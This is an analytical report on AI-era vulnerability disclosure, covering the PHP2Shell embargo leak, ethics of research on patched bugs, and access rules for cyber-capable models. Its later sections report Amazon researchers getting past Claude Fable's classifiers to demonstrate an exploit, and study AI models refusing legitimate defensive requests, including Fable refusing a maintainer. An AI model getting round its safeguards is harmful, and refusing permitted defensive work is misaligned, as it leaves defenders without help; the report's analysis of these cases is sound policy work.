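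Calif posted its video about half an hour after PHP announced the new release date. The video showed the attack working against several targets and revealed more details. Calif deleted it, but copies kept circulating. The Foundation believes the video sped up other people's work on exploits (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

Chainguard's experience on 16 October may be more worrying than either leak. According to its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, the company heard only that something was coming in PHP, and it found the flaw that night using its own tools and a leading AI model. Most attackers would probably have needed longer, because Chainguard has expert staff. But the hint it worked from contained no more than Project Zero's early notices do.

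The leak did help some defenders. CERT-EU and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the remaining hours to tell organisations to prepare, and CERT-EU advised those that couldn't patch immediately to consider disconnecting exposed applications from public networks.

#### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the patch under embargo. The PHP Foundation says the company broke the embargo by publishing container images (ready-to-run software packages) with the fix more than six hours before the agreed release. Attackers could then study the repaired program while almost everyone else was still waiting for the fix.

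*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) lists Lorenc's three reasons: Chainguard had found and exploited the flaw with little effort, much about the coming fix was already public, and several security vendors had confirmed attacks. He said that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is evidence of attacks, and that anyone, customer or not, could use the new images. He also apologised for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers.

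Adermann replied that nobody had confirmed a working attack. The reports described people probing servers and trying to exploit them. He said Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team, but Lorenc said he had notified the disclosure group immediately. Barnes notes that neither account makes clear who was told, or when.

Both sides accepted that real attacks can justify ending an embargo early. PHP's announcement reserved the right to release sooner if there was evidence of active exploitation or details of either flaw became public. The two sides disagreed about whether failed attempts count and who gets to decide. Barnes argues that if probing is enough, embargoes become impossible, because somebody is always probing. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition would also exclude failed attempts. But an attempt that closely matches a secret flaw is better evidence of a leak than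 ordinary scanning, so reconsidering the schedule would have been reasonable. The group, or at least PHP's developers, should make that decision, since the other distributors bore the risk.

#### Attacks before and after the fix

Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that Amazon saw attempts to exploit the bug starting on 17 October, three days before the public leak. Whoever made them may have heard about the bug privately or found it independently.

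OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes requests that reached the security company's decoy servers at 21:57 on 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix. The decoys can't be broken into, so the requests show only that somebody tried to break in. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company blocked its first such request at 10:37 on 21 October, nearly three hours after Chainguard's release. Nothing connects that request to Chainguard, and the attempts OffSeq recorded came too early to have resulted from studying Chainguard's images.

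By Sunday 25 October, CrowdSec had seen 1,187 internet addresses send such requests, but no mass exploitation. No public exploit worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation. Dusch said that several screenshots of successful attacks came from specially modified systems, and the security company Sophos withdrew its report of a successful attack. But John Hultquist of Google said on social media that limited exploitation might already have begun.

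Chainguard's six hours seem to have done little damage in the first few days, partly because the flaws happened to be hard to exploit on default settings. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, six hours would have been plenty of time to work out an attack from the repaired program.

#### Versions without a fix

An embargo couldn't protect servers that weren't going to get a patch. OffSeq lists PHP versions 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected. PHP released fixes for 8.2 and later, and source-code backports existed for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Owners of servers running versions older than 7.4 had to rely on another supplier, block the attacks some other way, or upgrade.

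Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15%) on versions that no longer receive support. The true share is probably higher because many servers don't reveal their version. The servers counted may or may not have been open to attack. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

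The affected range was the most useful part of the announcement for those owners because it showed that even very old installations had the flaw. Attackers could learn the same thing from it. PHP's developers still published the range with the fix, and nobody seriously suggested that they shouldn't have, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bug's origin is too dangerous to publish.

### Should projects still use embargoes?

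Under the Linux kernel's mid-2026 guidance, anyone who uses AI to find a bug should treat the bug as public. In the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. Reporters should still keep the reproducer, the input that triggers the bug, out of public messages and say only that they have one. The rule goes further than Stanley, who in April was tempted to treat AI-found bugs as public. The embargo periods in the kernel's rules now apply mainly to bugs that people find without AI.

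Software teams outside the kernel also see many people report the same bug. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let customers of an online shop get goods for free. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, and he asks how many others found it and kept quiet. Like Kaufman, he favours shorter deadlines, and he wants vendors to start repairing critical flaws as soon as a report arrives.

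The PHP case gives some support to both positions. Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day, and Wiz reported it within two weeks. The overlap isn't very surprising, because all three were auditing PHP just after powerful auditing tools became available. But the public leak came 70 days after the first report, and the earliest known attack attempt came only three days before the leak. Evidently, several honest researchers can know about a flaw for weeks without attackers using it.

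If the PHP team had applied the kernel's rule in August, it would have discussed the flaw openly about ten weeks before it had a fix ready to release. Given what Chainguard achieved after one hint, attackers would probably have had working exploits long before website owners could install a fix. Most kernel flaws are less exposed than this one, because an attacker usually needs some access to the machine first. The kernel's rule may be a poor choice for software that accepts requests from the whole internet, even if it suits the kernel.

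#### The case for fewer embargoes

In October 2026, the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, began dividing reports by severity instead. It asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public bug tracker. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) says other projects should do something similar.

His argument is mostly about the burden that secrecy puts on developers. Developers who handle a flaw in secret can't use their public code repository or the automatic tests that depend on it, and they can't ask the community for reviews. They also have to remember who knows about which bug. Large companies have teams for this and still make mistakes, while volunteers do it at night and on weekends. The process was designed for a few hundred reports a year and now must handle a few hundred CVE records a day.

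The kernel's documentation also says that a small private group is less likely to find the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can do only limited testing. The PHP team's two-year stall may be only a partial example. Outsiders might have proposed a better compromise, but the Foundation blames the stall on how the team made decisions and on its lack of staff, and openness alone wouldn't have fixed either problem.

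Bressers admits that leaving a critical flaw in a public tracker for months might help attackers, and he calls much of his own argument speculation. curl's policy avoids this risk for the most serious flaws by covering only less severe ones, but it depends on rating severity correctly, which is difficult. For example, the kernel's developers saw nothing special about Copy Fail until someone published an exploit.

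#### The case for keeping them

In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, however fast AI finds flaws and writes exploits. Red Hat sells a Linux distribution, so it benefits from advance notice more than most volunteer projects do. Its distribution was also among those without an update when Copy Fail became public.

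Red Hat's interest is legitimate, because its customers can't install a fix it hasn't built. In the PHP case, the embargo gave suppliers time to prepare and let firewall companies write rules before release day. Even ten weeks didn't leave everyone ready, since distributors were still packaging the fix when the news leaked. But if the announcement had come in August, they would have had no fix to package.

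Severity seems a better reason for an embargo than the way someone found the flaw. Secrecy takes developers roughly the same effort for a minor flaw as for a critical one, but it protects users far more when the flaw is critical. The embargo should be shorter when more people are likely to find the flaw. An AI-found flaw in popular software may justify a few days to prepare the release instead of 90, provided that developers can repair it that quickly.

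Handling more flaws in public would also create more work for distributions. If projects stop privately warning them about less serious flaws, distributions will learn of more fixes at the same time as attackers and will have to work out for themselves which of their versions need the fixes. Bisection tools could help with that, but not while a publicly reported flaw has no fix.

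## How do researchers justify work on patched vulnerabilities?

Researchers usually justify this work by pointing out that the bugs already have a fix and that the code is public. Those are good reasons to think that an experiment did no harm, but weaker reasons to think that the resulting tool is harmless, because people can use it on other bugs and on products that never received the fix.

Disclosure rules rarely cover patched vulnerabilities, so researchers mostly decide for themselves what is safe to publish. Security conferences increasingly ask them to explain that decision in a short ethics statement in the paper.

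### LLMBisect's ethics statement

The ethics statement in *LLMBisect* is a typical one, three short paragraphs long. The researchers expect no "adverse impact on individuals or groups", and they defend the work on four main grounds:

- The bugs already have fixes in the Linux mainline, the main upstream version of the kernel.
- The analysis used only public code.
- It involved no personal or sensitive data.
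- The work should help developers and maintainers deal with security threats.

#### Bugs that already have fixes

The bugs were already public and had fixes, so the researchers didn't expose an unpatched flaw. Anyone running the newest kernel was safe from these bugs.

But most Linux machines run older or modified kernels, and fixes have taken a year or more to reach some Android phones. The age of the test bugs reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. They had CVE numbers from 2023 and 2024, so most were more than a year old when the paper appeared at the NDSS conference in February 2026.

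The researchers acknowledge this problem in their introduction, where they write that N-days often don't get timely fixes and that slow patching of Linux and Android could affect billions of users. They cite unpatched systems to show that the tool is useful, but don't account for them when they argue that it is safe.

The researchers could also have made a better argument, that their experiment gave attackers almost no new information about the origins of these bugs. Every test bug had a "Fixes:" line naming its origin, so the origins were already public, apart from the 11 lines that the researchers corrected. This argument covers only the experiment, though. The tool is most useful for fixes that lack a "Fixes:" line, and the origins of those bugs may not be public.

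#### Public code

Researchers who use only public code haven't broken into anything or betrayed a confidence, but their results may not have been public already.

The work of Cheng and colleagues on version data makes the difference clear. They ran their tool, Vercation, on 342 public CVE records, and it flagged 134 of them, about 39%, as having incomplete version data. Of those 134, 108 named only a single vulnerable version. (The abstract describes the errors as 134 incorrect versions, which makes the problem look much smaller than it is.)

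Each of those 108 results could help an attacker as much as a defender. The code and the database were already public, but nobody had published the corrected list.

#### No personal data

Leaving out personal data protects privacy, but the main danger here is that someone will break into an unpatched system. Such an attack can harm people who were never part of the research, such as the patients whose hospital appointments were cancelled because of WannaCry.

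The researchers add that they used language models without incorporating any copyrighted material. This is hard to take literally, since Linux code is copyrighted, and people use it under a licence. They probably meant that they had permission. The slip is harmless, but it suggests that they took less care with this statement than with the rest of the paper.

#### Help for maintainers

The claim that the tool helps maintainers is plausible, given its accuracy on well-documented Linux fixes. But it can help them only if someone sends them the results. The researchers don't say in their ethics statement whether they sent their 11 corrections to the kernel's CVE team. Doing so would have had a small but definite benefit.

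### How other studies chose their bugs

Xiao et al., Pu et al., Tran et al., Wijayadi et al. and Cheng et al. don't end their papers with an ethics statement, so readers have to judge their approach to risk from how they chose their bugs and from remarks elsewhere in the text.

Xiao and colleagues took the clearest precaution by using only Firefox bugs whose fixes had been in Mozilla's public code for at least 90 days. They don't explain why they chose 90 days, but it seems reasonable for Firefox. The median fix reached users after 19 days, so most people would have had the repaired browser for about ten weeks. The same wait would be too short for Pixel phones, which took a median of 181 days to get kernel fixes. It may also be too short for other software that includes Firefox's JavaScript engine, such as the GNOME desktop for Linux, which updates on its own schedule.

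The researchers state no minimum age for the Windows bugs, which they chose partly because a program could check whether each attack had worked. The bugs date from January and February 2026 and the study came out on 8 June, so the patches were probably at least 100 days old by then.

Pu and colleagues began with 116 cases from Google's KernelCTF programme and kept the 100 that had a fix in the upstream code and a vulnerable kernel that would start in their test setup. They wanted bugs already proven exploitable, with published exploits to compare with the agent's work. Using these bugs also limited the harm, because an input that crashes the kernel adds little once a full exploit is public.

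Tran and colleagues took their 190 JavaScript flaws from an existing benchmark. They write in their conclusion that they discuss challenges for coordinated disclosure, but their discussion section covers only successes, failures and threats to the validity of the results. They do report notifying someone about an error in the scoring program of a competing tool.

Cheng and colleagues came closest to findings that should have been reported to someone. They noticed that projects sometimes fix the newest branch but overlook older ones, leaving users of those branches exposed. Where they describe this problem and the faulty CVE records, they don't mention reporting them to the projects or the database. They also write that the developers of Binutils and Libarchive, two widely used tools, urgently need a reminder to fix flaws promptly. But they measured the delay between a fix and its CVE record,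 so a reminder to publish the records sooner would have made more sense.

| Study | Main reasons for choosing the bugs | Where unpatched systems come up | What the study offers their users |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMBisect* | Known origins to check answers against | The introduction, but not the ethics statement | More accurate version data |
| Xiao and colleagues | Recent fixes, with attacks that a program could check | Throughout | Advice to ship patches faster and prevent more bugs |
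| Pu and colleagues | Proven to be exploitable | The background section | Help in deciding which fixes are urgent |
| Tran and colleagues | An existing benchmark with public fixes | The introduction, as the reason for the tool | A way to test whether a system is vulnerable |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | A varied set of real bugs that they could rebuild | The introduction and closing discussion | Advice to install patches promptly |
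| Cheng and colleagues | Public fixes in common C and C++ software | A passage on neglected branches | More accurate version data |

All six studies acknowledge that many systems go unpatched, mostly to show why the research matters. A vendor could use what the studies offer, but the owner of a router that no longer gets updates can do very little with it.

#### Recent bugs make better tests

Bugs patched long ago are safer to study because more people have installed the fix, but they make worse tests because the answers may be in a model's training data. As models train on more recent data, researchers have to use more recently patched bugs, which remain unfixed on more systems.

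Wijayadi and colleagues used old bugs but partly avoided this problem by rebuilding the programs and stripping out names that a model might recognise. They saw no apparent memorisation of specific bugs in the runs they inspected. Researchers could instead test models on new bugs immediately and wait before publishing the details. They could still release the overall success rates at once to warn defenders.

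#### Finding a different bug

Research that starts from a patched bug can also lead to an exploit for a different one. In 7 of the 26 successful attacks that Wijayadi and colleagues recorded, comparing the two versions influenced the agent's search but didn't lead it directly to the flaw it exploited.

The programs were old, so developers may have since fixed these other flaws, but starting from a patched bug doesn't guarantee that. The researchers would have to check the current version, and if the flaw is still there, they have found a zero-day and need to report it.

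#### Keeping the experiment contained

Researchers also take precautions while the experiment is running. Wijayadi and colleagues attacked only services inside their own test network. They warn that an agent capable of exploiting a target may also attack the test system to get credit. Pu and colleagues ran their agent in an isolated container and barred it from searching online for existing proofs of concept.

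These measures stop agents from looking up answers and help protect outsiders during the test, but they do not protect people with unpatched devices after the results are published.

### What reviewers require

Conferences often refer authors to the Menlo Report, ethical guidance for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 and has since archived. It has four principles, which apply to people a study might harm even if they aren't its subjects:

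- Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to accept a risk, and protecting those who can't. Router owners can't consent to a study they have never heard of, so the researchers have to consider their interests for them.
- Beneficence means weighing likely harms against likely benefits and reducing the harms where possible.
- Justice means sharing the risks and benefits fairly.
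- Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law and being open and accountable about the research.

Justice is probably the hardest principle for bisection research to satisfy, because people whose devices no longer get updates bear much of the risk while most of the benefit goes to people who use supported software.

#### USENIX Security

USENIX, a computing association that runs one of the four leading academic security conferences, made these broad principles more specific. Its 2025 guidelines encouraged authors to consider all the people and organisations with a stake in the research, not just the most obvious ones. For 2026 it required every submission to include this analysis on a separate page, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025).

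Li (2026) quotes part of the 2026 rule in a University of Edinburgh lecture, *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*. The rule requires authors to consider everyone the research might affect, including companies and society at large, and to explain how both the research and its publication may affect each group "now and in the future".

People with unpatched systems clearly belong in that analysis. LLMBisect's ethics statement would probably not satisfy this rule, because it doesn't mention those people, attackers, or how anyone might use the tool later. ACM CCS, another of the four conferences, refers its 2026 authors to the same policy.

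Authors also have a reason to keep their ethics analysis short, because any ethics appendix counts towards the 20 pages allowed for an accepted paper under USENIX's 2027 call for papers.

#### NDSS and IEEE S&P

NDSS, which accepted *LLMBisect*, has asked for less. In recent calls for papers, it has told authors to address ethics if their work involves human subjects, may put people at risk or raises other ethical or legal concerns. Authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability should also discuss how they plan to disclose it. The LLMBisect researchers studied bugs that were already public, so they could reasonably have thought the disclosure rule didn't apply to them.

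In its recent rules, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expects researchers who identify a vulnerability in a deployed system to avoid needless harm to users and to protect them where possible, normally by telling the vendor. It considers 45 to 90 days' notice before publication reasonable. The rules should cover a product that lacks an old fix, because it is deployed and its users are still vulnerable.

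These disclosure rules work fairly well for a researcher who finds one vulnerable router. They help less when someone publishes a tool that could find thousands, because there is no particular vendor to notify yet. The USENIX requirement to consider future effects applies most directly to that situation.

### The case for studying patched bugs

Researchers can check their results on patched bugs, because an attack that works on the old version and fails on the patched one probably exploits the right flaw. If a tool finds nothing in a program with no known bugs, nobody can tell whether the tool missed a bug or there was none to find.

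Researchers who study patched bugs also have no new flaws to keep secret. If they found 200 unknown kernel flaws instead, they would have to report each one, wait for fixes and hope that nobody leaked the details. Details leaked during the PHP embargo even though it covered only two flaws.

The alternatives have serious drawbacks too. Artificial bugs are harmless, but success on them may not carry over to real software. Attacks on live systems would be realistic but could hurt people. Patched bugs are real, and researchers can study them on their own machines.

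Defenders need the results because many still plan as if writing an exploit takes weeks, as it once did. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Claude Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before Windows Autopatch delivered the patch to any device. Attackers can run the same experiment privately and have no reason to publish what they learn.

Defenders can also use proofs of concept directly. Tran and colleagues found that 70.2% of the CVE patches they examined included no test files. Someone who installs such a patch has no ready-made way to check that it works, and a proof of concept would provide one.

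#### Objections

This argument is stronger for running the experiments than for releasing everything they produce. Xiao and colleagues could warn defenders by publishing success rates and times without the exploits.

The argument that attackers can already do the same work from public code is also weaker than it seems, because maintainers can read that code too. If public code made a tool useless to attackers, it would make the tool useless to maintainers as well. Researchers who say that their tool saves maintainers a lot of work need to explain why it wouldn't save attackers the same work.

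"The bugs are already patched" is a fairly good defence of bisection tools such as LLMBisect, because attackers can often test a target instead of tracing the bug to the commit that introduced it. It is a much weaker defence of tools that turn patches into exploits, where that reasoning doesn't apply, although researchers test both kinds of tool on similar patched bugs.

A ninety-day waiting period helps people whose updates are slow, but even a longer one wouldn't help people who will never get an update. In their case, researchers can only avoid naming specific vulnerable products or decide that the benefit to everyone else is worth the added risk.

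The LLMBisect researchers were probably right to publish. Their experiment revealed very little about the bugs they tested, and accurate data on which versions are affected are more useful to maintainers than to most attackers. Their ethics statement would have been more convincing if it had included that argument.

### Questions a sound statement would answer

The conference rules and the objections suggest six questions. The LLMBisect researchers could have answered most of them in a paragraph or two.

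1. Who still runs software without the fix, and can they get it? For Linux kernel bugs, this includes people waiting for phone updates and people whose devices will never get one.
2. What will readers learn that they couldn't easily have found before? For the 200 test bugs, they would learn little beyond the 11 corrected origins.
3. What could someone do with the tool on other bugs, now or with a better model? They could search for vulnerable versions that no advisory lists, for a few dollars per bug or less.
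4. Did the study turn up a vulnerable product, a missing backport or a wrong public record, and whom did the researchers tell? The 11 corrections belonged with the kernel's CVE team.
5. How long had the fixes been public, and was that long enough for the slowest users? An answer based on the typical user would leave out the people most at risk.
6. Do the people who bear the remaining risk share in the benefits? If they don't, why is the work still worth publishing? An honest answer for LLMBisect would admit that the tool does nothing for the owner of an abandoned router.

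## Who should have access to the tools and models?

Researchers decide whether to publish the tools they build, and AI companies decide who may use the models inside those tools. The companies' decision is becoming the more important one, because recent models can do most of the analysis without a special tool.

### Publishing the research tools

*LLMBisect* makes its code public "to facilitate further research", and Pu and colleagues promised in February 2026 to release their Linux kernel agent for the same reason. Tran and colleagues published their tool for attacking JavaScript packages, along with its prompts and test set. But Fang and colleagues offered the prompt for the GPT-4 agent they tested in 2024 only on request, because OpenAI had asked them not to publish it.

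Publishing a tool's code lets other researchers find its mistakes. Tran and colleagues compared their own tool with PoCGEN, an earlier one with public code, and found that PoCGEN's checking program accepted some attacks that didn't work. After they corrected the error, PoCGEN running on GPT-4o-mini had no successes against command injection, a type of flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

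Publishing the code also helps small projects. Large vendors and skilled attackers can build a bisection tool from the description in a paper, so withholding the code mostly affects people who can't, including volunteer maintainers and attackers with little skill. This is a stronger argument for publishing bisection tools than for publishing tools that write exploits.

Withholding specialised tools also achieves less as models improve. LLMBisect's design made a large difference with o1, but Claude Sonnet 5 later traced most of a set of Java bugs without a specialised tool. Tran and colleagues' tool also helped a recent model much less than an old one.

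Pu and colleagues built their agent on Codex, OpenAI's general programming agent, and gave it standard software for running and debugging a kernel. Taking away the debugger made little difference to the results. A capable attacker could probably assemble something similar from the paper alone.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable

If most of the capability comes from the model, restricting the model should have more effect than withholding the tools used with it. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely and offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure important software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the original group at about 50 partners, and Anthropic announced about 150 more in June.

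On 9 June Anthropic released the next version in two forms, both built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic sorts such work into four groups.

| Type of work | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
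|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, or finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, asking about historical vulnerabilities | Allow it |

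Tracing an old, patched bug to its origin appears benign under this scheme, but writing an exploit from a patch is high-risk. One reason Anthropic gives for blocking automatic exploit writing is that exploits can be built from patches.

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic deliberately set Fable's to block some requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch.

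Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable for everyone until 1 July.

In its own tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine programming work more often.

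### Why the same request can be harmless or harmful

Suppose someone gives a model the fix for the invented message library and asks what input would crash version 3.2. An engineer at the router manufacturer might ask this to confirm that the routers are vulnerable, and later use the same input to check the repair. An attacker might ask it as a first step towards writing an exploit. The code and the fix are public, so having them doesn't show whether the person asking is an engineer or an attacker.

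The age of the fix isn't enough to decide who should have access either. Questions about a flaw patched ten years ago are usually harmless. A flaw patched this morning is much more useful to attackers, but it is also the one defenders most urgently need to understand.

In Anthropic's view, whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier with access only to the conversation has to rely on the user's claims about both. Anthropic described making safeguards both strong and precise enough as a major challenge, and in June it knew of no AI developer that had done so for a model as capable as Mythos.

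### Fable's refusal to help a maintainer

Madhavapeddy ran into this problem in August 2026, when he asked AI models to look for flaws in cohttp, the web library he was repairing. Fable refused, and he had no access to Glasswing. DeepSeek V4 Pro did the work. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it.

The fix wasn't public yet, so he was asking Fable to search for unknown flaws, and Anthropic treats that more strictly than work on known ones. But Anthropic mainly wants to block searches that find flaws other widely available models can't. DeepSeek found these flaws, so by that standard the request was probably low-risk, and Fable refused it because of the safety margin.

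That standard is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows whether another model could find a flaw until somebody has found it. Requests to analyse a published fix should be easier to judge, since the flaw is already known.

An attacker whom Fable refuses can also switch to an open-weight model, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reported that many attackers already use cheap open ones. The developer of such a model can't monitor how people use downloaded copies or take those copies back. Fable's refusal therefore delayed a maintainer and probably protected nobody. But this was one case with a fairly simple flaw, so it is weak evidence about restrictions on harder work.

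### Access for verified defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic now relax their safeguards for people who prove their identity and describe their work. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in early 2026 and has had two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, since August. Anthropic's programme has had three levels since October. The table gives the terms in force around the start of December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI.

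| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Models with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Checking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests | The same models |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | The same models |
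| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, checking vulnerabilities and patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | The Blue models, newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |

An open-source maintainer with a paid account and government identification can apply for Defense Access as an individual, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Madhavapeddy could now apply to use Mythos for the work that Fable refused. In August, Anthropic's programme covered neither model, and it still doesn't cover Fable. A maintainer who wants to turn a patch into a full exploit, perhaps to show distributions how urgent the patch is, would need to belong to an approved organisation.

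In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's fairly wide access with Anthropic's, which then covered about 40 organisations. That contrast has partly reversed for individuals. Anthropic now offers verified individuals its strongest cybersecurity models, while OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 for anyone who has only Blue.

#### Who gets left out

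Companies can refuse an application or withdraw access later. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. Open-source projects have contributors all over the world, so such rules may exclude some maintainers of widely used software. The June suspension showed that a government can also cut defenders off from a model overnight.

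Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. OpenAI itself argued in *Daybreak* (2026) that a few organisations shouldn't hold all the best defensive capabilities. It gave the example of widely used open-source projects, most of which depend on fewer than ten developers for nearly all their new code.

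#### Help for open-source projects

Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme behind the PHP audit, gives projects engineering help as well as access to models. Under the terms in *Patch the Planet* (2026), a project receives ChatGPT Pro, credits for running OpenAI's models, and conditional access to Codex Security, which scans code and drafts patches. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it and help write the fixes. By June, more than 30 projects had committed to take part, including curl, Python and Go.

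Trail of Bits engineers built a system that works out the pattern behind each flaw in old CVE records, then searches other code for the same mistake. It found many additional flaws. Attackers could search the same way, so open-source projects benefit from having someone check their code first.

The engineers' help is at least as important as the models, because better access also creates more work. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) cites a Chainguard executive who recalls banks using leading models to find vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix. Reports and enquiries to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Wider access to models that find flaws may add to maintainers' workload, although using the same models to sort reports and trace bugs could reduce some of it.

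Anthropic has also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. But volunteers who run a small library may find it easier to download an open-weight model than to apply to any of these programmes.

### How often safeguards refuse defenders

The best data on how often models wrongly refuse defenders come from models released in 2024. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

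The refusal rate was 22.7% for requests to assess vulnerabilities, the category closest to work on patched bugs, and 43.8% for requests to make systems more secure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of all requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's open model Llama 3.3. These figures somewhat overstate how often the models refused outright, because Campbell and colleagues also counted answers that were too vague to be useful.

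The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their defensive role or permission, and 11.6% of other requests. Students may have mentioned these mainly when asking for something sensitive, so the difference doesn't prove that mentioning them caused refusals. But mentioning them evidently did little to prevent refusals, which supports checking people's identity outside the conversation, as both companies now do.

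Evidence about newer models is less precise. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure covers all users and includes justified refusals. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, but gave no number.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". It also tested its models on requests for advanced work such as building exploit chains and getting past login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with normal access and 2% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

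Those refusals show that Blue gave almost no extra help with exploit writing. Many of them were probably what OpenAI intended, so their rate isn't a rate of wrongful refusals. For exploit writing, the important difference in access is between Blue and Red, and individuals normally can't get Red.

### What delay and cost can still achieve

Restricting the strongest models can still slow attackers if the alternatives are worse. An open-weight model could find the flaws in cohttp, but writing exploits is often much harder. Kimi K3 triggered most of the flaws in Wijayadi and colleagues' tests but exploited none of them. Only Mythos Preview built exploits in Xiao and colleagues' Windows tests. An attacker without access to it would have had to write those exploits by hand or keep trying with weaker models.

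In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic argues for delay on the grounds that Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time" to fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Delay can have lasting value for zero-days, because a flaw that developers find and fix during the window is gone by the time better models spread.

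The benefit of delaying wider access to better models is more temporary for patched vulnerabilities, because developers publish new fixes every day and attackers can use the models on each new fix once they spread. The delay has a lasting effect only if vendors use it to shorten the patch gap, for example by releasing updates more often, as Mozilla has done. An abandoned router won't get a fix during the delay, but its owner may have time to replace it.

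Restrictions also raise attackers' costs, but the effect depends on the task. Needing several more attempts at a $4 Linux proof of concept would deter few people. A Windows exploit cost about $2,000 even with Mythos Preview, and someone using a weaker model might spend as much and not get a working exploit.

Verified access also lets companies look for misuse. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data for this purpose, and it can remove a member who breaks the rules. Nobody can withdraw access from someone running an open-weight model on their own machine.

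A sensible test for restricting a capability is how much it adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic proposes this test for judging jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers a dangerous new capability, but finding it today adds nothing because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

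By this test, companies have little reason to stop people from tracing patched bugs, because cheap and openly available models can already do it fairly well. They have more reason to verify people who want exploits, as long as openly available models remain much worse at writing them.
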